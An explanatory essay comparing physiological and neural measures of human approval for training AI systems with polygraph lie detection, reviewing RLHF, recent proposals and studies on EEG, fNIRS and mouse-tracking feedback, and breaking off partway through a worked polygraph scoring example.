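# What lie detection research teaches about physiological measures of human approval

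## Why anyone would read approval from the body

A bodily measure of approval is a program's estimate of how much a person approves of an AI system's output, based on signals from the body or brain rather than what the person says. The signals may be the brain's electrical activity measured at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), blood flow in the outer brain, heart rate, or sweat on the fingertips. Some researchers propose training AI systems on such estimates, alongside people's deliberate ratings or in their place.

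Lie detection is the closest precedent for reading approval from the body. For about a century, examiners have recorded people's breathing, blood pressure and sweating during questioning and treated the recordings as evidence about something the person may want to hide. Much of that experience is discouraging, but some of the problems will rarely arise when a person rates a chatbot's answers. It is easier to tell which problems still apply after looking at the ratings and their flaws.

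### From rating to reward

AI developers mostly find out what people approve of by asking for explicit feedback, which is a rating, choice or comment that a person gives deliberately. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns this feedback into a reward signal, the number that training pushes an AI system to increase. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the steps. People judge a model's answers, and developers use the judgments to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the first model against the reward model's scores, and can repeat the process with new answers and judgments.

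In a common version a rater sees two answers, A and B, and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers assume that scores and choices hang together like this:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Raters should be equally likely to choose either answer if the scores are equal, and should choose A about 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as the formula allows. The scores are then used in place of human judgments, and the model may produce huge numbers of answers that no human reads.

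So a good deal depends on the original clicks, which carry little information. One click covers a whole answer and does not show which sentence pleased or annoyed the rater. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and a rating from 1 to 10 at most about 3.3 bits. Clicks also cost money to collect. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, describes RLHF as slow and expensive, and notes the mental effort it demands of raters.

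Some ratings do not reflect what the rater thinks, because the rater was careless or insincere. Suppose 90% of attentive raters prefer answer A to answer B, but a fifth of all raters click at random. The recorded preference for A drops to 82%, so the reward model still learns to favor A, but less strongly. Insincere ratings can teach it the wrong preference. If raters give high scores to a polite answer that bored them because they think their employer expects it, the reward model will learn to reward politeness, and more ratings of the same kind will reinforce the mistake. A developer has trouble telling carelessness from insincerity using the clicks alone. A recording of the rater might help with both, by showing that the rater was not paying attention or did not like an answer they praised.

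Bodily measures would not help with a third failing, which is that a rater may believe a fluent but false answer. The rater's approval is then sincere, so a bodily measure would detect the same mistaken approval that the rater states.

### The proposals, 2021 to 2026

The idea of rewarding machines for involuntary signs of human satisfaction goes back at least to Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal, but the current discussion starts in 2021, when the philosopher Robert Long published a short post on how brain-computer interfaces might help with AI alignment. These devices record neural activity and pass it to a computer. Most of the post's ideas came from conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. One concerned training schemes that rely on a human judge, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who won. Long suggested that a brain recording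 could give training a "richer approval signal" than a yes or no.

Long was unsure that physiological recording would be worth the effort. Someone would first have to link the recordings to actual sentiments, which might be hard because human reactions vary so much. Long also left open whether the result would beat simply asking people to rate things from 1 to 10. This doubt is stronger than it may seem, because moving from a yes-or-no judgment to a ten-point scale more than triples the information a single judgment can carry, without any extra hardware. An EEG headset produces far more data than a rating does, but most of it has nothing to do with the answer on the screen. Hubinger put the question in testable form by asking how much meaningful data, excluding noise, a person with a recording device produces in thirty minutes compared with a person who is only typing.

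One reader of the post suggested a better argument for recording brain activity. People cannot easily judge their own feelings on fifteen scales at once, but a brain recording might measure approval, amusement, disgust and excitement separately. The reader added that several of the relevant structures lie deep in the brain, where scalp electrodes are of little use.

AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people, took up the idea in December 2023. The company had originally put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, hoping to make people more capable. By its own account, it turned to alignment research when such interfaces no longer seemed likely to mature in time to help. It listed "Reinforcement learning from neural feedback" fourth among ten neglected research directions that it thought worth pursuing. These were first guesses, and the company reported no results for them.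 It hoped neural feedback would provide reward signals that fit the individual and carry more detail, but said the gain in quality would have to outweigh the practical difficulty of getting signals out of the brain.

Donoso's January 2026 proposal, "reinforcement learning from human brain", is the fullest version so far. Donoso argues that all deliberate actions, including clicking on a rating, originate in brain activity and so reflect only a small part of it. A brain recording is also incomplete, but if it contains something the actions leave out, a model could gain by training on it. Donoso would have annotators wear EEG headsets during ordinary RLHF sessions, which should add little to the cost, or lie in a brain scanner, which costs more and is less comfortable but reaches deeper regions. Eye tracking could show which part of an answer the annotator was reading when the signal changed.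 Heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity might contribute too.

The proposal adds one term to the score that training tries to raise, on average, across requests and answers:

$$\text{score} = r + \alpha B - \beta D$$

The quantities r, B and D all describe a single request and the model's answer to it. The first, r, is the score from the usual reward model, which developers have fitted to explicit feedback. The last term is also standard and penalises drift from an earlier version of the model. D is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is now than it was under that version, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The new part is B, which represents how strongly the brain's valuation regions responded to the answer, with a weight α. Because training generates answers that no annotator has seen, B would often have to be a prediction of the brain's response,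 made by a program that researchers had fitted to earlier recordings. Donoso offers the formula as a framework and reports no experiment with it.

Interest has since spread beyond theory. *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) describes a system that detects a user's unspoken "that's not what I meant" in brain waves. *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the data company Encord has begun recording the brain waves of workers who produce training data for robots. Before deciding whether to expand, Encord will check that the extra labels improve its customers' models, which is the same condition AE Studio set.

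### Beside ratings, instead of them, or above them

A developer could use a bodily measure in three quite different ways that require very different degrees of trust in the measure, although people discuss these proposals as one idea.

The most modest use of bodily measures is as an extra input beside the ratings. Donoso says that brain data should complement what people say, not replace it, and lists several ways to do this. Ratings could get more weight when the signals suggest that the annotator was confident. Signs of discomfort could count against an answer. The reward model could also learn to predict brain signals along with ratings, which might make it more robust. For any of these uses to help, the measure needs incremental validity, meaning that it improves the judgment beyond what the ratings already supply. A measure that is wrong quite often can still be useful, provided somebody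 checks how often it is wrong and weights it accordingly.

A developer might also use the measure to replace ratings where they are impossible or would get in the way. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) is aimed at people with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, who may be unable to type or speak reliably. A program estimates their satisfaction from EEG and uses the estimate to steer an image generator while they use it. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) relies on error-related potentials, brain waves that follow an event the observer perceives as a mistake, because a person watching a robot produces them without stopping to press anything. Both measures should be compared with the feedback otherwise available. Even a mediocre estimate of satisfaction may be far better than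 none for a user who cannot type or speak, but a healthy annotator could click a rating instead.

The ambitious use is to treat the body as ground truth, so that when the recording contradicts the rater, training follows the recording. None of these works proposes this explicitly, but some of their language suggests it. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* recommends error-related potentials because they arise "automatically and involuntarily". Donoso credits automatic brain processes with a degree of objectivity that human-generated data lacks. But an involuntary response isn't necessarily an accurate measure of approval. A blush is involuntary, but an onlooker still has to guess whether it comes from guilt, anger or a warm room. Routinely letting the body overrule the person requires that the body can't be mistaken or misled, and the other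 two uses require nothing like this.

A single setting can determine whether the brain signal adds to explicit feedback or overrules it. Suppose two answers have reward-model scores of 2.0 and 1.8, so explicit feedback favours the first. The brain term B is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, and the drift penalty is the same for both. If α, the weight on B, is 0.1, the totals are 2.01 and 1.89, and the first answer still wins. If α is 0.5, the totals are 2.05 and 2.25, and the second wins, though the developer may still describe the brain signal as a complement. Whether 0.5 is too high depends on how often the signal is right when it disagrees with the person, and measuring that requires evidence from a source other than the signal or the person.

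### The lie detector as precedent

Lie detection has always aimed at the third use. People use a polygraph, a machine that records several bodily reactions at once, because they don't want to rely on the person's word. Measuring approval from the body also follows the same steps as lie detection.

| Step | Lie test | Bodily measure of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Lying, or recognising a detail of the crime | Approving of an AI's output |
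| Indirect signal | Sweating, breathing, blood pressure, brain waves | Brain waves, blood flow in the brain, heart rate, sweating |
| Comparison | Reactions to other questions or other details | Reactions to other outputs, or to a resting baseline |
| Threshold | A cut-off above which the examiner reports a positive result | A cut-off for "error", or a running score without one |
| Consequence | Suspicion, a lost job, or a cleared name | A change in how the AI system behaves |

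No level of sweating means "lie", just as no level of brain activity means "approves", so the examiner has to compare reactions. In the comparison question test, the most common polygraph test, the examiner compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to other unsettling questions. The concealed information test has the narrower aim of detecting whether a person recognises details that only someone involved would know. In its brain-wave version, the examiner looks for the P300, a wave that peaks roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds after a rare or meaningful item appears. In each case the result is a difference between two reactions, which depends on the comparison chosen as much as on the person.

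Lie detection and approval research also share equipment. According to Edaily's *한양대, 뇌파 활용 차세대 과학수사 기술 개발* (2026), a team at Hanyang University in Seoul has used AI to improve the accuracy of a brain-wave test that identifies suspects. Researchers hope to measure approval in the same way, by training a program to estimate a mental state from brain waves. Both fields call such a program a decoder.

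Reading approval from the body differs from lie detection in three ways, so the precedent does not settle whether it can work. First, raters mostly cooperate. A guilty suspect has a strong reason to defeat the test, while someone who has agreed to wear a headset and rate answers usually has none. This removes much of what makes lie detection hard, but not all of it, since a rater who gives insincere ratings to please an employer may not want the headset to reveal that.

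Approval also comes in degrees. A lie test is normally used to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone took the money, but people can approve of an answer somewhat, or like its content and resent its tone. This is partly an advantage for training, because a reward signal can be a number on a scale and nobody has to choose a cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* criticises earlier systems for reducing brain responses to "error" or "no error" and discarding the rest. But a degree of approval is much harder to verify afterwards than whether someone took the money.

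The most helpful difference from lie detection is that training can pool readings. A lie test has to reach a verdict on one person, often from a single session, whereas training averages over many judgments by many people. Suppose each reading equals the true approval a, plus a bias b that all readings share, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The average of n independent readings still contains a + b, but the standard deviation of its noise is only σ/√n. With 100 readings, the noise falls to a tenth of its original size, so a signal far too weak to judge one person could still be useful for training. Averaging does not reduce b, however. If the signal responds to surprise as well as to approval, the average will favour surprising answers no matter how many raters contribute. Noise is therefore a much smaller problem for measuring approval than for detecting lies, but the problem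 of knowing what the signal means is just as large.

### How to say how good a test is

Reports on lie tests and brain decoders often give a single accuracy figure, which is seldom enough. *When a brain interface should undo a command* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) makes this point about a brain-wave checker that reverses a user's unwanted commands. Whether the checker helps depends on how often commands are wrong, how many of the wrong ones it catches, and how often it interferes with correct ones.

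The same numbers apply to approval. Suppose a rater reads ten answers, a decoder scores the rater's disapproval of each, and the experimenters know from an independent source that the rater really disapproved of four. That knowledge is the criterion, or ground truth, and the share of answers the rater disapproved of, here 40%, is the base rate. The four disliked answers score 9, 8, 6 and 2. The other six score 7, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1.

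If the experimenters flag every score of 6 or more, they catch three of the four disliked answers, a sensitivity of 75%. They correctly clear five of the other six, a specificity of about 83%. Moving the cut-off raises one figure and lowers the other. At 8 or more, they clear all six but catch only two of the four. Neither figure accounts for the base rate, which strongly affects how far anyone should trust a single flag.

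Researchers use the area under the curve to judge the decoder without choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Here, the disliked answer scores higher in 19 of the 4 × 6 = 24 possible pairs, which gives an area of about 0.79.

Every number in the example except the decoder's scores depends on the criterion. Experimenters who stage a theft know for certain who took the money. To find out whether a rater approved, they will probably have to ask the rater again, perhaps the next day and with more time to think. If the rater is still being polite, the decoder's correct reading will count as an error.

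## How current systems turn bodily signals into feedback

Several research groups have built parts of the systems that Donoso and AE Studio have in mind. They have worked with simulated robots, video games, film reviews, generated images and chatbot answers, using similar steps. They record a signal, clean it, cut out the segment for each judgment, and train a decoder on labeled segments. They then turn the decoder's output into a reward or a decision.

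### From the sensor to the reward

The choice of sensor limits the feedback a system can provide. EEG registers voltage changes within milliseconds, but electrodes on the scalp also pick up blinks, muscle tension and electrical interference from mains power. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure blood flow in the outer brain, is less affected by movement, but its signal lags brain activity by about five to seven seconds. If a chatbot makes a good joke and then a factual error two seconds later, it will be hard to determine from the fNIRS signal which one the reader reacted to.

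Researchers clean the recordings to remove whatever they do not want the decoder to use. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, the image-generation study, started with 64 channels, discarded five that mostly track the eyes and heart, and filtered out interference from mains electricity. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, kept only frequencies between 1 and 20 Hz, where they expected the slow waves of an error response. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used fNIRS and kept only fluctuations slower than one cycle every five seconds.

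The researchers then have to choose which parts of the recording to analyze. Error-related potentials follow an event, so Kim and colleagues aligned each segment with the moment a person saw the outcome of a robot's action. Santaniello and colleagues slid a window of five to seven seconds along the recording, in steps of one or two seconds. The image study used the stretch from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before participants pressed a button to give a rating, to keep the finger movement out of the data. This works well in a laboratory, but it depends on a button press, which the intended users may be unable to make.

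To train the decoder, researchers pair each window with a label and adjust the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A decoder estimates whatever the labels describe, and the same recordings can support several sets of labels. For *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017), researchers in Freiburg recorded EEG from people who watched robots perform an action correctly or incorrectly. They could decode both whether the action was correct and which type of robot the person was watching.

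Most decoders output a probability, which still has to become feedback. In the robot study by Kim and colleagues, p is the estimated probability that the observer would see the robot's latest action as a mistake. The reward for that action is

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

The simulation supplies r_env, which reflects only success and collisions, and α is again the weight on the brain signal. If p is 0.5, the decoder's output favors neither outcome and the reward does not change. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the reward falls by 0.09. The image study uses a cruder rule. If the estimated probability that the user is satisfied falls below 0.5, the system rewrites the prompt and generates another image, up to five times. The EEG determines only whether the system tries again and is not used for training.

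### What the decoders can tell apart

The image study tested most directly whether EEG reveals approval. Ten healthy volunteers, with an average age of 21.5, each completed 130 trials. They read a prompt for five seconds, saw it with an image for three seconds, and rated the image "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". They then rated it again, and the researchers discarded every trial where the two ratings differed. From the remaining trials, they used at most 50 "Satisfied" and 50 "Unsatisfied" trials per person.

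With so few trials, accuracy depended a good deal on the choice of decoder. The best one, a network already trained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, classified 80.68% of the trials correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and its area under the curve was 0.88. A much simpler statistical method reached 77.85%, and a small neural network trained from scratch reached 70.20%.

About 80% accuracy is respectable for two seconds of EEG, but it applies only to clear-cut cases. The researchers dropped inconsistent ratings because they believed an undecided person does not produce a distinct error response. That is a reasonable way to test whether there is any signal. A system in everyday use has no pair of ratings to compare, so it cannot drop the undecided cases and will probably be less accurate.

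The researchers also tested which electrodes the decoder depended on. Accuracy fell to 75.88% without the frontal electrodes and fell least without those over the areas that control movement. This makes it less likely that the decoder was merely detecting preparation for the button press. But the frontal electrodes are nearest the eyes, so the decoder may have been picking up differences in how people look at images they like and images that disappoint them.

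Santaniello and colleagues tried to use fNIRS to distinguish good performance from bad. They recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27 and analysed data from 23 of them. The participants watched a program move a block with a robot arm, land a spacecraft or steer a bird between pipes, and in other sessions they controlled the action themselves. When the program was in control, it began each attempt with good moves, then switched at a random point to bad ones until the attempt ended. The researchers labelled performance before the switch as good and performance after it as bad. A finer set of labels separated mediocre from terrible play.

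They report F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

The decoders distinguished good play from bad with an average F1 score of 67%, compared with 50% for chance. A decoder would get that score if, for example, it caught 60% of the bad stretches and 75% of its alarms were correct. With three levels of performance, the average was 46%, compared with 33% for chance. Decoders trained and tested on a single person did better, scoring 79% with two levels and 75% with three.

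None of the labels recorded what the viewer thought. Someone who didn't notice the spacecraft drifting, or who enjoyed the crash, was still labeled as watching bad performance. Some participants called watching the spacecraft and the bird "boring", which may have weakened their reactions. The labels also partly depended on time, since every failing attempt began well and ended badly. Any slow drift in blood flow over an attempt, whatever its cause, could therefore have helped the decoder predict the labels.

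### What a signal adds to the text

A program can often predict what people will think of a text from its words alone. A decoder given both the text and a brain recording may therefore score well even if the recording contributes nothing, so researchers have to compare it with a decoder given only the text.

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, made this comparison with recordings from an existing dataset. Twelve people had read about 400 sentences from film reviews while an EEG cap recorded their brain activity and an eye tracker followed which word they were looking at. Together, they produced 840 measurements per word. The readers had to judge whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative, but they never said which of two sentences they preferred. The researchers created the preferences later by using labels that came with the sentences to rank every positive sentence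 above the neutral and negative ones.

The decoder, a language model with eight billion parameters, had to pick the higher-ranked sentence of a pair. It was right 79.3% of the time with text alone, 82.9% with text and EEG, and 75.4% with text and random noise in place of the EEG. A second version of the model scored 79.1%, 81.6% and 77.4% in the same conditions. The EEG improved accuracy a little, but the ranking reflected how kind each review was to its film, and a reader can recognise gushing praise and still dislike the sentence.

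The noise condition rules out the possibility that the decoder improved just because it had more numbers to work with. But the 7.5-point gap between EEG and noise overstates the benefit of EEG, because noise made the decoder worse than it was with text alone. Adding EEG improved the decoder by 3.6 points over text alone.

Real EEG from the wrong moment would be a stricter control than noise, since it has all the usual properties of EEG except the connection to the sentence. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) works out such a comparison for people working with robots. For each sample i, it calculates how much the prediction loss L, a measure of error, falls when EEG joins the existing inputs:

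$$G_{s,i} = L(\text{without EEG})_i - L(\text{with EEG})_i$$

The researchers then shuffle the EEG among the samples, keep every other input in place, and calculate how much better the system does with the matching EEG than with the shuffled EEG. If the matching EEG has no advantage, any improvement did not come from the person's reaction to that event. Calculating the gain for each sample also shows where EEG makes the system worse. If EEG lowers the loss by 0.3 on one sample and raises it by 0.1 on the next, the average gain is positive, but the system would have done better to ignore the EEG on the second sample.

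Harada and Oseki then trained a small language model to write positive reviews, using preferences from the EEG decoder. They compared it with one model trained on text-only guesses and another trained on human ratings. Only 47 of the sentences had suitable human ratings, so they used the same 506 pairs for all three models. Another language model rated the EEG-trained model's reviews about as positive as the others, or slightly more so. The EEG preferences were evidently good enough to train on, but the text-only preferences worked nearly as well, so little of the success can be credited to the EEG.

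The study with the best labels in this group used no brain recordings. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had 59 crowd workers question chatbots about topics the workers had chosen. In the main comparison, the workers saw two answers side by side and marked which they preferred. About ten times a second, a website recorded the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

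Reward models given only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time, barely above chance. The chatbots were all good enough that a reader new to the topic rarely found an obvious error. A different kind of model, given mouse and gaze data, reached 64%. It reached 62.7% without gaze and 60.9% without the mouse, so the mouse contributed more. Mouse movement is behaviour, not physiology, and recording it requires no headset. People tend to finish reading an answer they like, which requires scrolling if the answer is long. For short answers, which needed no scrolling, the model relied more on gaze.

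The improvement from 55% to 64% is probably inflated. Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the part they later tested the model on. Without this selection the model scored 60.7%, so the real improvement may be nearer five points than nine. Some of the mouse measurements also include the time when workers were marking their preference, and may partly reflect the act of answering.

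The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had a larger model score their answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. The average score rose by 0.12 with text-only predictions, by 0.35 when the predictions used the mouse without gaze, and by 0.19 when they used both. Adding webcam gaze thus made the training less effective than using the mouse alone, even though it had made the predictions slightly more accurate. The researchers suspect that the prediction model had overfitted to noise in the gaze data, which did the most harm with long answers.

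Training on the workers' stated choices raised the score by just 0.11, but the researchers had to use a different training method for them. The predictions based on mouse movements came with a degree of confidence and the choices did not, so the method used for the choices could not give more weight to the clearest cases. The smaller gain therefore does not show that tracking people's mouse movements works better than asking them.

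Some systems that use "gaze" do not measure anyone's eye movements. In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a program that predicts from a text how long readers would look at each word. They spread each prediction over the neighbouring words, mostly to the right, because people reading English take in more on that side. In one setting, spreading the predictions gave a reward model an accuracy of 74.8%, up from 69.2% when it used the same predictions word by word. The method may well be useful, but it adds no information about how a particular rater read a particular answer, because the predicted gaze comes entirely from the text.

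### Acting on the signal

Better decoding is useful only if it improves the system that receives the feedback. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to reach past obstacles, pick up an object and carry it to a goal. They took the EEG from a public dataset of 12 people who had earlier watched a different robot. Nobody watched the simulated arm as it learned. Instead, the researchers ran stored EEG segments through the decoder one after another, and they do not explain in their paper how they matched reactions to the first robot with the simulated arm's actions.

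The arm's success rate was 0.22 without the brain signal. With the signal, it was 0.33 at a weight of 0.1, 0.30 at 0.2, and peaked at 0.37 at 0.3. It then fell to 0.26 at 0.4 and 0.14 at 0.5, which is worse than with no brain signal. The arm collided least often at a weight of 0.5, and the researchers think it had become too cautious to finish the job.

These averages hide enormous variation. The spread was ±0.38 around the 0.22, and ±0.45 around the 0.37. A success rate cannot go below 0 or above 1, so spreads this wide mean that the arm mostly either succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gap of 0.15 would reach twice its standard error only with about 60 independent runs in each condition:

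$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.38^2 + 0.45^2}{60}} \approx 0.15$$

The decoder also supplies a number at every step, whereas the ordinary reward arrives only when the arm succeeds or hits something. An arm that constantly receives small extra rewards may explore differently, whatever the source of those rewards. Training the arm on shuffled decoder outputs would have shown how much of the improvement depended on human reactions, but Kim and colleagues report no such test. They do report that the arm learned faster with nearly all 12 people's decoders, including those with only moderate accuracy. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but the same pattern would appear if the content of the signal hardly mattered.

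The image study has a similar gap. Five people used the system with seven image generators and said whether they were satisfied with the final image. Satisfaction rose for every generator, for example from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 28% with the weaker Stable Diffusion XL. But the study compares the final images only with the first ones. Neither the main text nor the supplementary material tests a version of the system that keeps rewriting the prompt without EEG. The model that rewrites the prompt receives the earlier prompts and the image but not the brain signal, so it could have produced better images without EEG.

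A rough calculation suggests how much the EEG might have contributed. Suppose that rewriting the prompt never helps, and that the decoder accepts 80% of the images that satisfy the user and 20% of those that do not. With GPT-4o, 65% of first images were satisfactory. If the system kept trying until the decoder accepted an image, the share of satisfactory images would rise to

$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.8}{0.65 \times 0.8 + 0.35 \times 0.2} \approx 88\%$$

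That is close to the reported 92%, so the EEG could account for most of the improvement. With Stable Diffusion XL, the same calculation gives 12%, far short of the reported 28%, so rewriting the prompt probably accounted for much of the improvement there. A proper test would compare the EEG with stopping at random and with a plain "try again" button. The supplementary material also lists a success rate of about 70–75% for the strongest generators, which matches neither the rate for the first images nor the rate for the final ones in the main results.

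A newer system tries to identify what went wrong, which would be more informative than "try again". It is the system described in reports of an AI that can detect an unspoken "that's not what I meant". KAIST, a South Korean university, developed it with Microsoft Research Asia and announced the work in September 2026. *Neural Value Alignment*, the paper describing it, had appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August. The system's decoder uses the EEG of people watching an AI at work to distinguish their reaction when the AI has misunderstood their goal from their reaction when it pursues the right goal in an unexpected way. If someone is thirsty, fetching a broom is the wrong goal, while fetching a bottle when they expected a cup is only a different method. The AI reconsiders the goal in the first case and changes its approach in the second.

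In simulations, an AI that used both signals adapted faster to a sudden change of goal than one that used either signal alone or relied on the person's visible behaviour. The comparison with behaviour is valuable because an AI without these signals would have to use behaviour instead. The researchers decoded EEG from real people, but the evidence that an AI can adapt this way comes from simulation. The announcement gives no figure for the decoder's accuracy.

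The five studies with detailed results differ most in what their labels describe and what they use for comparison.

| Study | People and task | Label used for training | Main result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | EEG from 12 people who had watched a robot; simulated arm | Whether the robot's action was an error | Success 0.22 without EEG, 0.37 at weight 0.3, 0.14 at weight 0.5 | No brain signal; no shuffled signal |
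| Santaniello and colleagues | fNIRS from 25 people watching or controlling an agent | How well the agent performed | F1 of 67% for two levels, 46% for three | Chance; people new to the decoder |
| Harada and Oseki | EEG from 12 people reading film reviews | Whether the sentence was positive | 82.9% with text and EEG | Text alone 79.3%; text and noise 75.4% |
| *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* | EEG from 10 people viewing images; 5 in the user study | The viewer's rating, if given twice | 80.68% accuracy | Chance; no rewriting without EEG |
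| Chang and colleagues | Mouse and webcam gaze from 59 people using chatbots | The user's choice between answers | 64% accuracy | Text alone 55%; each signal removed in turn |

### New people and new tasks

Training a decoder for each new rater takes time, so developers would like one that works as soon as the rater puts on a headset. Santaniello and colleagues tested this by leaving some people out of the training data. On those people, the average F1 for telling good play from bad was about 49%, no better than chance. With three levels of play, it was about 29%, slightly below chance. The best two-level result was 54%, from people watching the robot arm.

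Their decoders had looked much better on unseen data from people already in the training set. Part of that difference is real, because people's brains and skulls differ and the sensors never sit in quite the same place. The overlapping windows may also contribute. A six-second window that advances one second at a time shares five seconds of data with its neighbour. Unless researchers keep neighbouring windows together, the decoder may be trained on one and tested on another that is almost identical. This cannot happen when the decoder is tested on a new person, so those results are the safer guide.

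Adjusting the decoder with a fifth of the new person's recording helped somewhat, raising the average F1 to about 55% for two levels and 41% for three. Each task lasted two to five minutes, so a fifth was at most a minute of data. The researchers also built decoders that estimated how far the agent strayed from good play on a continuous scale, which would suit a reward signal better than two or three categories. Within the training group, these decoders explained about four-fifths of the variation. For new people controlling the spacecraft, the most promising case, they explained 1%, and 23% after the adjustment.

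The other studies leave the question more open. Kim and colleagues trained each person's decoder on data from the other eleven people, but a robot arm's performance is a very indirect measure of a decoder. Harada and Oseki held back only sentences for testing, so their test data came from the same 12 people as their training data. According to the image study's supplementary material, performance is still limited without calibration for each user.

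A cooperative rater can provide calibration data by rating some answers aloud or with a click while wearing the headset. A lie examiner cannot get comparable data, because a suspect will not supply labelled lies about the crime. Poor transfer therefore means that a bodily measure of approval takes more work to develop, but does not rule it out. The developer still has to ask people for their opinions, at least at the beginning.

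Some companies hope to remove even that step by collecting enough data. The German neurotechnology company Zander Labs reports in its *2025 in Review* that it has gathered 1,000 EEG datasets, and presents this as progress towards decoders that need no calibration. In *Aligned Machines*, it says it wants to turn human cognition into "data, rewards, and signals". A larger collection may well help with differences between people, since the 25 people in the fNIRS study are a small sample for learning what brains have in common.

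Data from more people would not necessarily help a decoder work on a new task. Most decoding research uses controlled tasks in which the participant sits still and one thing happens at a time, whereas events in a conversation are not so clearly separated. Klug and Zander (2026) ran a pilot study to test whether existing EEG decoders for mental workload and unspoken agreement also work in spoken conversation with an AI. They built two conversational tasks, a spelling bee and a sentence-completion exercise, and software that aligns each spoken word with the decoder's continuous output. Without this alignment, nobody would know which words the listener agreed with.

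The trial by Encord and Zander Labs takes place further from the laboratory, in a Californian warehouse. Drawing on a visit by the news site TechCrunch, 钟 (2026), in *脑电波会成为物理AI的下一个突破口吗？*, describes a worker there pulling blocks from a wooden tower while a headset records brain waves. The companies want to label moments of error, intention and surprise. They also think brain activity could show when a task is demanding enough for a robot to need its most powerful model. PCWPlus' *Agyhullámok segítségével tanítanák és tennék ügyesebbé a robotokat* calls the experiment early-stage and says its aim is not to read thoughts.

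Encord can run its planned check on its customers' models without knowing exactly what the headset measures. But skilled workers and good video might improve a robot by themselves, so the result will be easier to interpret if Encord also trains robots on the same recordings with the brain-wave labels shuffled.

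## Whether any signal is specific to lying or to approval

Polygraph examiners, like Encord, can get useful results without knowing exactly what they are measuring. On average, liars show more of whatever the test measures than truthful people do, but that does not mean the test measures lying itself. This uncertainty matters most when examiners use the test on people or in situations that researchers have not studied.

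### The comparison question test, step by step

Suppose money is missing from a shop's safe, and a clerk who did not take it agrees to a comparison question test. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by a committee of scientists, such a test begins with an interview that lasts from half an hour to two hours or more. The examiner explains the procedure, asks about the clerk's health and the missing money, and goes over the questions so that they both understand them the same way.

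Many examiners also stage a demonstration. The clerk picks a playing card and then, while connected to the machine, denies having picked it. The examiner tells him which card it was. According to the National Research Council, the main purpose is to convince people that the polygraph can catch their lies, and examiners sometimes deceive them in the process. In *Scientific Basis for Polygraph Testing*, Nelson (2015), a polygraph examiner and then president of the American Polygraph Association, instead regards the demonstration as a practice run and argues that the test works whatever the person believes about it.

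The examiner records three main channels. Two tubes around the chest and abdomen track breathing. Electrodes on the fingers or palm measure skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active. A cuff on the upper arm tracks the pulse and relative changes in blood pressure. According to Nelson, skin conductance contributes most to the result and breathing least. In the studies Nelson reviews, lying goes with shallower or slower breathing and a slower heartbeat.

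The clerk answers a series of yes-or-no questions. Relevant questions are about the crime, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?" Comparison questions are about more general wrongdoing, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" In the probable-lie version of the test, the examiner steers the clerk into answering no to the comparison questions, assuming that nearly everyone has stolen something and that the denial will worry him. In the directed-lie version, the examiner tells him to lie. In theory, an innocent person will react more to the comparison questions and a guilty person more to the relevant ones. The examiner goes through the series at least three times.

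To score the test, the examiner compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a comparison question, one channel at a time. Each comparison gets a score from −3 to +3, and a negative score means that the relevant question produced the stronger reaction. The examiner then adds up the scores. If the cut-offs are −6 and +6, a total of −6 or lower counts as deceptive, +6 or higher counts as truthful, and anything in between is inconclusive.

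Now suppose that a previous employer fired the clerk over a theft he had not committed. He can truthfully deny taking the money this time, but he knows what happened the last time somebody asked him such a question. He once took a stapler home from work, and lying about it hardly bothers him. With two relevant questions in the series, his scores might look like this:

| Round | Skin conductance | Blood pressure | Breathing | Total |
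|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Second | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Third | −2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
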